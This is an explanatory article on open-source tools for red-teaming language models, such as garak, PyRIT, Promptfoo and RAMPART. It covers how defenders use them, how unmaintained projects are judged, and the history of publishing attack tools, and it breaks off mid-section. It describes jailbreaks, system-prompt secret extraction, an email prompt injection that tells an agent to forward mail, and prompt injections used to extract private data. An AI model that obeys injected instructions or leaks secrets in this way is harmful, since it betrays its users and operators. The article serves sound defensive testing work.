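# Open-source attack tools for language models, and their value to defenders once maintenance stops

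## What an LLM attack tool is, and what "unmaintained" means

An LLM attack tool is software that sends hostile inputs to a large language model (LLM), or to an application built on one, and records which inputs succeed. Testers define success by the kind of failure they are worried about. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that the model follows against the wishes of its user or operator. Testers also look for leaked personal data, invented facts and insecure code. Security staff call this testing red teaming, a term taken from the military.

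Many of these tools are open source, which means the developers publish the code, usually on the hosting site GitHub, and anyone may run, copy or change it. When the developers stop work, the code usually stays online, and a defender who finds it has to decide whether it is still worth running. The answer can vary between parts of the same tool, so it helps to look at those parts first.

### The four working parts

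In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared four tools: NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval, and Giskard, from the company of the same name. They found that all four share a basic design, in which the tool pairs attacks with evaluators, runs them against a target model and compiles the results into a report. Any such tool also needs code to reach the target, so it has four parts: an attack set, a connector, an evaluator and a report.

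A harmless test shows what each part does. Suppose a tester edits the hidden instructions of a company's customer-service chatbot to include a dummy code word, "heron", and an order never to reveal it. The attack set might contain fifty requests for the word, some direct and others framed as part of a story or a translation exercise.

The connector sends each request to the chatbot and extracts the answer from the response. In *LLMFuzzer*, a small tool its owner no longer maintains, the user sets up the connector with a few lines in a settings file: the chatbot's web address, the names of the fields that carry the question and the answer, and any login headers or cookies. If the company's developers rename one of those fields, the connector fails, even though nothing is wrong with the fifty requests.

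The evaluator then searches each reply for "heron". Text matching costs little to run and is easy to inspect, but it misses a reply that spells the word backwards. Using a second model as the evaluator might catch that, but it costs more and the model makes its own mistakes. Finally, the report stores the input, reply and verdict for every attempt.

Microsoft's own team has run nearly this test. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the tool on Gandalf, a game by the company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. One model wrote the requests, Gandalf answered them, and a scorer checked the answers for the password.

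Each project has its own names for the parts. In the table below, the garak terms come from *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), and the PyRIT terms come from Microsoft's post announcing the tool.

| Part | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Attack set | probes, plus "buffs" that reword or encode them | datasets and attack strategies |
| Connector | generators | targets |
| Evaluator | detectors | scoring engine |
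| Report | full log, "hitlog" of successful attacks, HTML summary | memory, which stores the conversations |

In garak, the term "generator" confuses newcomers because it refers to the target, which generates the replies. Any Python function or web interface that returns text can serve as a generator.

### Attack success rate

The main figure in most reports is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts, as judged by the evaluator, divided by the number of all attempts. If the tester sends each of the fifty requests four times and 30 of the 200 replies contain "heron", the rate is 15%. The repetition matters because, as Microsoft points out, a generative system can answer the same input differently each time. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. Someone who draws ten requests at random from this set, with each attempt independent of the others, has about an 80%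 chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of getting the word at least once.

The success rate depends on both the target and the tool, but people often quote it as if it described the target alone. When Brokman and colleagues ran the jailbreak sets of all four tools against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reported success rate was 55% with garak's 802 prompts, 48.6% with CyberSecEval's 251, 9% with PyRIT's 310, and about 8% with Giskard's 90. The tools used different attacks and evaluators, and some of the evaluators misjudged a fair share of the replies. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the tool's name and version.

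Tools can even differ in whether a high score is good or bad. DeepTeam, a testing package from Confident AI, scores each test 0 or 1 and reports the share of tests that scored 1 as a passing rate, so a higher figure is better (Confident AI, *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*).

### Static attacks and attacks that a model writes

A static attack is an input written before the test begins, which the tool sends unchanged to every target. In a model-written attack, a second model writes the input during the test. Brokman and colleagues distinguish the two by when the input is written, so a prompt that a model produced last month and the developers stored in a file still counts as static.

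An attack is adaptive if someone or something adjusts it to the target's replies or defences. Model-written attacks need not be adaptive, since a model can write a thousand fresh requests for the code word without receiving any answers. PyRIT supports both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks. In single-turn mode, it sends one prompt and scores the reply. In multi-turn mode, it uses the score to write the next message, and continues until it reaches the tester's goal or a stopping rule ends the conversation. garak also has an adaptive probe, which uses a model that its developers fine-tuned on conversations in which earlier targets had failed.

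Static attacks take little compute to run, and every target gets the same ones, so a tester can compare results across models or across months. But their coverage is limited, and Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan can make an audit brittle. They add that well-protected models may detect some or all of the prompts that ship with garak. Model-written attacks can test for weaknesses nobody anticipated, but they take more compute and two runs rarely match.

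In the 2024 comparison, garak's mostly static jailbreak set succeeded more often than PyRIT's model-written jailbreaks, with success rates of 39% to 73% across four models, against 7% to 30% for PyRIT. This isn't a clean test of the two methods, since the tools also used different evaluators and asked the targets to do different things, and both projects have changed a good deal since. Recent additions to garak include a multi-turn probe and a probe for the tools that AI agents use, according to Cankurt's *Garak*, a May 2026 entry on a software review site.

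### Kinds of tool

garak is a scanner, meaning that it comes with a ready-made set of attacks and produces a report at the end. Its developers modelled it on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, recommends it to a team that has just launched an internal chatbot and wants a first answer with hardware it already owns.

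PyRIT is a framework for scripted tests. The tester sets the objectives, writes the script and can edit the instructions of both the attacking and the judging model. Brokman and colleagues put it at the "do-it-yourself" end of their range, with garak and CyberSecEval towards the "ready-to-use" end, and they warn that PyRIT takes a lot of prompt-writing skill. The terms "scanner" and "framework" are used loosely, as Brokman and colleagues call all four tools scanners, while garak's own paper calls garak a framework.

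Promptfoo is an application tester, which means it attacks the whole product, including the hidden instructions, documents and tools around the model. Developers can set it to run automatically whenever they change their code. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) shows how testers of this type tend to divide their attacks. The user picks plugins, which determine what the test tries to provoke, and strategies, which determine how the input reaches the target, such as in one message, over a conversation or in an image. In the example above, the code word would belong to a plugin and the translation exercise to a strategy.

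Scientists publish research code alongside a paper so that others can repeat the experiment. The best-known example is llm-attacks, the code for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues. It searches automatically for strings that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Research code often needs heavy modification before it runs against models other than those in the paper. Derczynski and colleagues give this as a reason for building garak. They integrated the llm-attacks method into it, so the attack can still be used if its original repository is abandoned.

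A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring so that different teams can compare results. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, does this for prompt injection against AI agents, and it measures defences as well as attacks.

Guardrail libraries appear on the same lists as attack tools but do a different job. A guardrail runs inside the live application and checks each user's input before it reaches the model, or each reply before it reaches the user. It sends no attacks. The technology overlaps, because evaluators and output guardrails both judge whether a piece of text is acceptable. PyRIT users can plug in Microsoft's commercial content filter as a scorer, and DeepTeam ships seven guardrails in the same package as its attacks. But poor maintenance has very different consequences for the two, since an outdated guardrail may let a real attack reach users, while an outdated attack tool gives its owner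 outdated evidence.

### From 2021 to 2026

Counterfit, the oldest tool discussed here, predates the public chatbots. Microsoft released it in early May 2021, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021). It is a command-line program whose sample targets included an image classifier and a fraud detector. LLMFuzzer's repository dates from May 2023, and Zou and colleagues published their attack two months later. Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, after finding that Counterfit did not suit generative AI, and acknowledged garak in the same announcement. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, and records that the security company CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy Dreadnode, which sells a commercial testing platform.

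### Four states of a project

Unmaintained software no longer receives fixes or updates, whether or not its owner has said so. Outsiders see only traces of what the developers are doing, so it helps to separate four states.

A project is *active* if its developers have changed the code within the past year. (The one-year cutoff is a convention, and six months would be just as defensible.) It is *dormant* if a year has passed without a change and the owner has posted no notice that work has ended. It is *declared unmaintained* if the owner has posted such a notice. It is *archived* if the owner has made it read-only on the hosting site, so people can copy the code but not change it there. A project can be both declared unmaintained and archived.

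LLMFuzzer's project page carries a notice that maintenance has ended and invites others to fork the code, that is, to copy it and develop it separately. But Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, still listed it as not archived in November 2024, almost nine months after the last change, so a defender who filtered out archived projects would have kept it. Microsoft's Counterfit is dormant, though its project page still invites contributions. When Ecosyste.ms checked in March 2025, nobody had changed the code since October 2023.

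Most users install Python tools from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which has its own archive label. PyPI's *Common questions* defines an archived project as one that no longer receives any updates. This label is separate from GitHub's, so a careful check covers both sites.

Dates are the other obvious sign. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a release is a numbered version that the developers package for users. Agent Security Index read these dates from GitHub on 9 November 2026:

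| Project | Latest release on GitHub | Last commit |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| garak | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
| PyRIT | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| DeepTeam | 1.0.9, 12 November 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
| AgentDojo | 0.1.35, 27 October 2025 | 2 June 2026 |
| FuzzyAI | none | 6 February 2026 |
| promptmap | none | 1 December 2025 |

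The top three rows are easy to read, and the package page for Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* confirms 1.1.0 as the current version. DeepTeam is harder to judge because its latest commit came more than eleven months after its latest release. The project looks nearly dormant from its releases but in normal use from its commits, and both impressions could be accurate. PyPI also offers 1.0.9, so people who install DeepTeam in the usual way may be running code from the previous autumn, without the newer work in the repository.

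Even the release date is slightly uncertain. AppSec Santa's review *DeepTeam* lists 1.0.4 as the November 2025 release. Either the developers went from 1.0.4 to 1.0.9 within two weeks, or one of the two listings is wrong and the package is newer than it looks.

FuzzyAI and promptmap, two smaller attack tools, have never had a release on GitHub, so there are no release dates to check. On the day of the reading, promptmap's last commit was about three weeks short of a year old, so it narrowly counts as active under the definition above.

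A lack of updates to research code may not mean neglect. By April 2025, llm-attacks had gone eight months without a change and had 63 open issues, according to Ecosyste.ms. A user who wants a working tool will see that as a problem, but a scientist who wants to repeat the 2023 experiment may prefer the code as it is, since later changes could alter the result.

A commit date also doesn't show what changed. The developers may have added a new family of attacks or corrected a typo in the instructions, so a repository with a commit from this week can still contain attacks that nobody has revised since 2023.

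## What defenders use open-source attack tools for

Defenders commonly use open-source attack tools in five ways: to run a first scan of a model, to support an expert-led exercise, to run a regression test before each release, to test a guardrail, and to provide a baseline in research. A tool's age matters more for some of these uses than for others.

### A first scan of a model

A first scan checks a model for well-known weaknesses. The tester gives the scanner the model's address and chooses which attacks to run. One run of the scanner garak can send thousands of prompts. Derczynski and colleagues wrote garak for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission and may want to explore a model by hand, and for security teams that want to check every new model with a script.

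The summary page lists the attacks with the highest failure rates first. It can also group results under published lists of risks, such as the Top 10 for LLM applications from OWASP, a security non-profit. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice of list changes the headline results, even when the log is the same.

Teams usually use the results to decide where to look next. A team comparing two models might drop the weaker one, and a team that has already chosen might add a guardrail or ask an expert to examine the category with the worst results. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* places this type of scan just before a model goes into production, though the company still labels the feature a preview.

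Someone should read the attacks reported as successful before acting on the results. Some of garak's evaluators search the model's output for phrases such as "Developer Mode" and count a match as a success, so a model that repeats the phrase while refusing could fail the test. Whether a successful attack is a problem also depends on how the model is used. Writing attack code on request is a problem in a customer-service chatbot, but may be what a security company wants.

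### An expert-led exercise

In an expert-led exercise, people decide which harms to look for and the tool does the repetitive work. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's red team spent six weeks testing Phi-3, a family of small open models, before release. The team prepared hundreds of prompts, some with images, across 15 categories of harm, including phishing, hate speech and election information.

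For the text models, the testers imitated two types of attacker. The low-skilled attacker asked for harmful content in plain English, while the intermediate one used public jailbreaks, encodings and translation into less common languages. PyRIT sent single messages in bulk and scored the replies using separate instructions for each category. In longer conversations, a model played the low-skilled attacker, but the testers tried the intermediate attacker's strategies by hand.

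The output was the rate of harmful replies in each category, for Phi-3 and for comparable models. Phi-3's developers used it to decide what further training the model needed, and the red team then tested the new version. After several rounds, harmful replies had fallen in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues caution that the percentages are inflated, because the team wrote its prompts to provoke failures. The fall from one round to the next is more informative, but it may overstate how well the final model would resist new attacks, since the developers had trained it in response to these tests.

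### A regression test before each release

A regression test reruns a stored attack after each change to check whether an old fault has returned. Each test pairs an attack that once worked with a rule for what the application should do instead. Defenders use the result, a pass or a fail, to decide whether to release the change. They rerun these attacks on chatbots because a new model, an edited instruction or an extra tool can undo an earlier fix without anyone noticing.

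Microsoft released a tool for this job, RAMPART, in May 2026. The name stands for Risk Assessment and Measurement Platform for Agentic Red Teaming, according to The Hacker News. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), PyRIT is for security researchers who look for unknown weaknesses from the outside once a system exists, while RAMPART, which reuses PyRIT's attacks, is for engineers still building the system.

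An engineer might use RAMPART to test an agent that can summarise and send email. The engineer writes a test in pytest, a standard Python testing tool, in which an incoming email contains an instruction to forward the message to a dummy address. A connector, which RAMPART calls an adapter, passes the email to the agent. The evaluator then checks both what the agent wrote and whether it used its send function. If the test fails, the team's development system can block the code change. Microsoft describes prompt injection of this kind as RAMPART's most mature area.

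Checking actions fills part of a gap in PyRIT, which, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, doesn't itself run agents, call tools or check whether a system enforces its own restrictions.

The two tools also work in sequence. A red team finds a weakness, an engineer turns it into a RAMPART test, and the test runs on every later change. After a real incident, engineers can reproduce the failure the same way and try variants of the attack against the fix. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft used RAMPART internally before releasing it. The announcement doesn't give the number of faults RAMPART caught internally.

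Because an agent may behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a threshold. Microsoft gives the example of requiring an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. The number of runs strongly affects how often an agent below the threshold passes. If a team runs a test ten times and requires eight safe results, an agent that behaves safely only 70% of the time would still pass 38% of the time. With 50 runs and 40 safe results required, it would pass about 8% of the time.

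For serious harms, 80% is also a low bar, because an attacker who sends three poisoned emails would have a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated runs take time and money. Webster says in *Promptfoo vs Garak* that teams often run a small subset of tests on every proposed code change and the full scan overnight.

### A worked example

Suppose a company runs 200 stored tests on its chatbot before and after changing the model. The chatbot fails 6 tests (3%) before the change and 19 (9.5%) after it. The team wants to know whether the increase could be due to chance.

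If every run is independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is √(0.03 × 0.97/200 + 0.095 × 0.905/200), or about 0.024. The observed difference of 0.065 is about 2.7 standard errors. If changing the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear less than 1% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 2 to 11 percentage points.

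The runs aren't independent, since the team used the same 200 tests both times. A better calculation counts only the tests whose result changed, and it supports the same conclusion whether all six old failures recurred or none did. If all six recurred, 13 tests got worse and none got better, which gives 13/√13, or 3.6 standard errors. If none recurred, 19 got worse and six got better, which gives 13/√25, or 2.6.

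A more serious problem is that stored tests tend to come in families, such as ten rewordings of one request, and a chatbot that fails one rewording is more likely to fail the others. Suppose the set contains 20 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same family. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the original 2.7 standard errors shrink to about 1.6, which is weak evidence. The 0.2 is an assumption, but the team can look at which tests failed. If most of the new failures are in one or two families, they probably reflect one or two faults, while failures spread across many families suggest a broader decline.

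If the failures are spread out, the team has good reason to delay the release. It still has to find the cause, since someone may have edited the hidden instructions or the evaluator when the model changed.

The calculation provides no information about attacks outside the set. The team stored the 200 tests because they had worked before or seemed worth checking, so they aren't a random sample of the attacks an adversary might try. The new model could do worse on these tests and better against a type of attack that the set lacks, or the other way round. The 9.5% figure also isn't the chance that the next real attacker succeeds. The team could fix all 19 failures and still be exposed to attacks it hadn't thought to store.

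### A test of a guardrail

To test a guardrail, a defender runs the same attacks against an application with the guardrail off and then on. The defender uses the change in the attack success rate to decide whether to install the guardrail and with which settings.

NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* gives an example using two of the company's own products, garak and the NeMo Guardrails library. NVIDIA scanned a sample chatbot four times, adding a layer of protection between scans. The layers were general instructions in the prompt, "dialogue rails" that refuse unwanted topics, and moderation, in which a model checks inputs and outputs. The table shows the protection rate, so higher is better.

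| Attack family | No protection | Instructions | Plus dialogue rails | Plus moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Requests for malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Completing slurs | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |

More protection didn't always help. The general instructions made the chatbot much better at refusing to write malware but worse at refusing to complete slurs. Resistance to jailbreaks fell after moderation was added, though it is hard to tell whether that drop was real without knowing the number of attempts.

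These figures are useful mainly as an illustration of the method. The log in NVIDIA's *garak run* dates one of the scans to December 2023, and the chatbot used an OpenAI model from the same period. NVIDIA has since repeated the scans with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Martin (2026) notes in *docs: refresh LLM security scan assets*, the proposal to publish those results, that garak now summarizes each attack family by the lower quartile instead of the mean, so the old and new figures aren't comparable. According to an automated reviewer's comment on the proposal, protection against one family of jailbreaks is no more than 11%, even with every layer switched on.

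NVIDIA acknowledges that the original experiment didn't check whether the guardrails also blocked legitimate requests. A filter that blocked everything would score 100% in every row. A defender therefore also needs to test the guardrail on ordinary questions and count how many it refuses. If a guardrail receives 10,000 legitimate customer questions a day and wrongly blocks 5%, it turns away 500 a day.

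### A baseline in research

To show that a new attack improves on existing ones, researchers run it and published attacks against the same models, score all the replies in the same way and compare the success rates. *AutoRed* (2025) introduces an automated method for writing attack prompts and compares it with four collections of human-written red-teaming prompts and four automated methods. Researchers who propose a defence can test it against the same attacks.

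Attack tools save researchers from rebuilding each method. By 2024, for example, PyRIT included GPTFuzzer, one of the four automated methods in that comparison. But beating a weak baseline proves little, so readers need to know which attacks the researchers chose and how much effort they put into running them.

### Evidence of adoption

Most of the evidence about who uses these tools comes from the companies that make them. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool, 130,000 are active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it. They published these figures when they announced the company's sale and don't explain how they counted users. Promptfoo also tests the quality of AI applications, so some of those developers may never have used it to run an attack.

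Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that PyRIT had 1,500 stars and 266 forks on GitHub in July 2024, though stars are only bookmarks and so are weak evidence of use. They also say that Microsoft's red team has used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. But *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports just over 80 operations, covering more than 100 products, between 2021 and October 2024. Lopez Munoz and colleagues' figure probably refers to products, and some of the testing may predate PyRIT.

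Other companies have built on these projects. Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming* names garak and NeMo Guardrails as foundations of the company's safety software. This is stronger evidence of use than a star count because Red Hat has put engineering work into the software, but it doesn't show how many customers run the scans.

However, some evidence suggests that many people who attack models still type the prompts themselves. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied Crucible, a website where people practise attacking LLMs. Only about 5% of users automated their attacks, even though the site gave them sample code for doing so. Crucible's users were playing a game and may not resemble company security teams.

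### What automated testing misses

Microsoft's red team, which built PyRIT, warns against relying on it alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that automation lets them try many more attacks and estimate how often a failure occurs. They still want people involved throughout, partly because people have to judge the results. A model can reliably detect hate speech in a reply, but it is less reliable at judging replies about medicine or cybersecurity, for which the team has called in specialists.

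Culture poses a similar problem. When the team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, its refusals carried over surprisingly well from its English safety training. But ideas of what is harmful differ between countries, so translating an English test set isn't enough. The team has also acted out conversations between chatbots and distressed users, including someone who had lost a loved one. Those replies contain no code word for an evaluator to find, and the team is working with psychologists and doctors on how to judge them.

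Automated tools can also miss weaknesses that involve the whole system. In one operation, testers used manually written prompt injections to discover an application's internal functions, got it to write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data. In another case, an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, let an attacker reach internal resources with a malicious video file. A tool that only sends prompts to a chatbot would have missed this flaw.

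The Crucible study seems to support the opposite view. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. When a user automated at least some of the work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and sells a testing platform, so they have an interest in the result.

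Their method may also favour automation. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, and used classifiers for many of the rest. A visitor who tried three messages and left therefore counted as a failed manual attempt. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions, so some of the difference may reflect persistence. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions.

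*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that average results from open competitions understate what a skilled attacker can do, because the participants range from experts to beginners. It adds that an automated method may make many more attempts than a person, which makes its success rate per attempt look poor even if it finds more weaknesses in less time.

The Microsoft and Crucible findings are easier to reconcile when their tasks are compared. A Crucible challenge usually has a hidden string to extract, so a program can check success with near certainty and keep trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly describe failures that nobody had written a check for, or that lay outside the model. Experts are most useful before anyone has defined success, and automation does well after that.

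People and programs also overlook different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that automated searches find. Automated methods had not found some strategies that people discovered, such as phrasing a request in the past tense. This difference may narrow as attacking models improve. Developers can also add an attack that people discovered to a tool, as Microsoft did with Crescendo, which unfolds over several turns of conversation.

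The main reason to automate testing where possible is cost. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that the expense of human work limits the number and variety of tests. Defenders can sensibly pay experts to find new failures and use software to test for them again.

### Open code and paid services

Open code lets defenders read every attack and the rule for scoring it. If a tool scores 12% of attacks as successful, they can check whether those attacks really worked, which is harder when a closed service supplies only the score. They can also change the code. In the "heron" example, a tester could add an evaluator that recognises the word spelled backwards. Similarly, Lopez Munoz and colleagues wrote a custom connector and scorers for the Gandalf game.

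Open-source attack tools have no licence fee, but running the tests costs money. A team that runs 200 tests ten times each pays for 2,000 conversations with the target, and pays more if a second model writes the attacks or scores the replies. Someone also has to maintain the setup and read the results.

Webster, one of Promptfoo's founders, says customers of its paid edition get a support agreement, shared dashboards, single sign-on, reports for auditors, alerts when a test fails and charts of weaknesses across releases. He is comparing his own product with garak, so his account isn't neutral. But his list includes no stronger attacks, so customers are paying mainly for help in organising the tests, which is worth more to a company with dozens of applications than to a single developer.

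The support agreement could matter most when something breaks, such as when a model provider changes its interface and the connector stops working. A paying customer can ask the vendor to fix it, while someone using a free tool has to wait for the project's developers or repair the code.

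## Whether publishing attack tools helps defenders more than attackers

Attackers can read and run a published attack tool as easily as defenders can. Such tools are dual-use, meaning they can help protect systems or harm them. In the 1990s, security researchers were already arguing over whether to release them. Most of the measured evidence comes from ordinary software rather than language models.

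### The arguments on each side

The main argument for publication is that it helps defenders who couldn't have built the tool themselves. A large AI company employs people to invent attacks, but a hospital that adds a chatbot to its website probably doesn't. *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* makes this case for a scanner from 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team. Mozilla points out that many companies run AI systems without a clear idea of where they are vulnerable. It argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN slightly stronger but the wider internet weaker.

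Publishing an attack tool also lets outsiders check a researcher's claims about how often the attack succeeds. Vendors find it harder to play down a fault that their customers can reproduce, so publication can push them to fix it.

One argument against publishing attack tools is that they reduce the skill an attacker needs. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, who can write the code from the paper. Finished code helps people who couldn't have written it, and an easy-to-use tool helps people with even less skill.

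Opponents also worry that an attacker can use a tool on the day it appears, while a defender may have to wait for a fix and then install it.

A published attack tool can help inexperienced defenders, such as a hospital, as well as inexperienced attackers. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether to release the tool. Much depends on how many attackers would have obtained the attacks anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, and on whether defenders can do anything about the faults they find.

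### SATAN and Metasploit

An early dispute concerned SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in April 1995. Users could scan a computer over the internet and get a list of its security holes, with advice on fixing them.

Brown (1995), in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*, reported that details of every flaw SATAN looked for were already public, but that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to look. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), a security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that an easy, widely available tool for finding old flaws increased the threat to sites that hadn't fixed them. It also told administrators that running SATAN would show them what an attacker would see.

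Mike Higgins, who led the US Defense Department's computer security team, compared the release of Satan to giving a gun to a 12-year-old. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995), he and others asked Farmer to restrict the program to a small group of responsible users. Farmer refused. He expected attackers to use it against many systems, and he thought the threat would finally make administrators repair them.

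Farmer and Venema took some precautions. *Summary*, a post to the Sun Managers mailing list, reproduces their plan to release SATAN to selected expert sites in February, to selected major sites in March and to the public on 5 April. CERT examined an early version and told administrators which holes to close. In their release note, Farmer and Venema called SATAN "a two-edged sword" and said they had more intrusive tools, which they didn't intend to give away.

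According to the Los Angeles Times, Farmer watched the hacker Kevin Mitnick steal an early version of the program in early February, before the staged release to selected expert sites had begun.

The disaster predicted for SATAN's release didn't happen. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads within a few weeks. Donn Parker, a security expert who had expected SATAN to help wreck the internet, conceded after a month that his predictions hadn't yet come true. A free-speech organisation sponsored this history, but messages from the time give a similar picture. Potter's *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (1995) quotes someone at ISS, which had a rival scanner, joking that the internet had survived the hordes.

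Farmer's hope that SATAN would prompt administrators to act also went largely unmet. In late 1996, a year and a half after its release, he surveyed about 2,200 systems, many of them hosting the websites of banks, newspapers and government bodies. He called the results "startling and depressing" in *Shall We Dust Moscow?* The episode is weak evidence for either side because nobody knows what would have happened if Farmer and Venema had kept the program private. Attacks might have been rarer, or the 1996 results might have been even worse.

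Metasploit, an open-source framework from the following decade, made the dispute more serious because it supplies exploits, which are programs that use a hole to break in. SATAN only reported holes. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier tried to measure Metasploit's influence in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, using four years of records from honeypots, which are decoy computers that log the attacks they receive. They identified activity clearly related to Metasploit and calculated its share of all attacks, and the findings didn't support their initial view. But a share of attacks can't settle the dispute, since some of Metasploit's users would have found another way in without it. Honeypots are also better at recording people who scan the internet at random than those who pick a victim.

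### Whether published exploit code leads to attacks

Larger studies have since compared software flaws that have public exploit code with flaws that don't. They use both records from security sensors on many organisations' networks and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw a number.

Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of them, sensors recorded attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. Attackers therefore used 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3/6.5) and about 2.6% of the others (2.4/93.5). Flaws with public code were nearly eight times as likely to be attacked, close to the factor of seven in the first *Prioritization to Prediction* report.

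Publishing attack code for a flaw was neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack. Four-fifths of the flaws with public attack code had no recorded attacks, and about 65% of the flaws that attackers used had no known public code.

The form of the code also seems to matter. Cyentia Institute's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* reports that, within a year of a flaw's publication, attackers used 37.1% of flaws with "weaponized" code, which is ready for use in an attack, and 16.5% of those with proof-of-concept code, which only demonstrates the flaw. They used 3.7% of all flaws. An attack tool packages attacks for easy use, so the 37.1% figure is probably the better guide to its risks.

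Volume 7 reports that, among flaws attackers used, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Some flaws are so easy to exploit that attackers don't need published code, which might distort the comparison. The analysts therefore repeated it for flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the gap grew to almost 30 times.

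None of these ratios isolates the effect of publication. Researchers who write exploits and attackers both prefer popular products with serious flaws, and researchers sometimes publish code because attacks have already begun. In the first report's more direct comparison, recorded attacks jump fivefold when exploit code appears. Product popularity is a weaker explanation for that jump, though the code's release may coincide with news coverage or better detection.

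Volume 7 also tests whether publishing code before a patch exists does extra harm. Attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when the code was published before the patch. The analysts say they ruled out every other explanation for the shift, but they tested only two: that early code speeds up repairs and that it speeds up detection.

The study counts days from the release of the patch, which leaves room for another explanation. Suppose researchers find two flaws on the same day and publish exploit code for both on day 50, and attacks on both begin on day 100. If one vendor issues a patch on day 30 and the other on day 120, attacks begin 70 days after the first patch and 20 days before the second. The method would show a shift of 90 days even though the attackers behaved identically. Some of the 98 days may therefore reflect slow vendors. Users are still in danger in either case, because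 they have no patch to install when the attacks start.

The results also give little support to the claim that publishing attack code early speeds up repairs. Organisations took an average of 63 days to repair flaws when the code came first, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Signatures, the patterns that security products use to recognise an attack, also tended to appear more slowly when the code came first. But the repair times measure how fast customers installed fixes, so they don't show whether publicity made vendors write them sooner.

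Duo, a security company, drew a more mixed lesson from the previous report in the series. Attackers had the advantage in nine of the 15 months studied and defenders in six, and Duo added that defenders also benefited somewhat from having code before a patch.

Kenna, which commissioned the research, sells software for deciding which flaws to fix, so it had an interest in the subject but no obvious interest in this answer. The analysts even suggest that publishing exploit code at all helps attackers more than defenders. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that researchers should wait to publish it until a patch is available and people have had time to install it.

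### What carries over to language models

Shevlane and Dafoe consider software flaws a favourable case for disclosure. Attackers are fairly likely to find such flaws on their own, so secrecy protects less. Programmers can also often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws* (2025) reports, for example, that the number of systems exposed to a flaw in NetScaler, a networking product from Citrix, fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in about a week.

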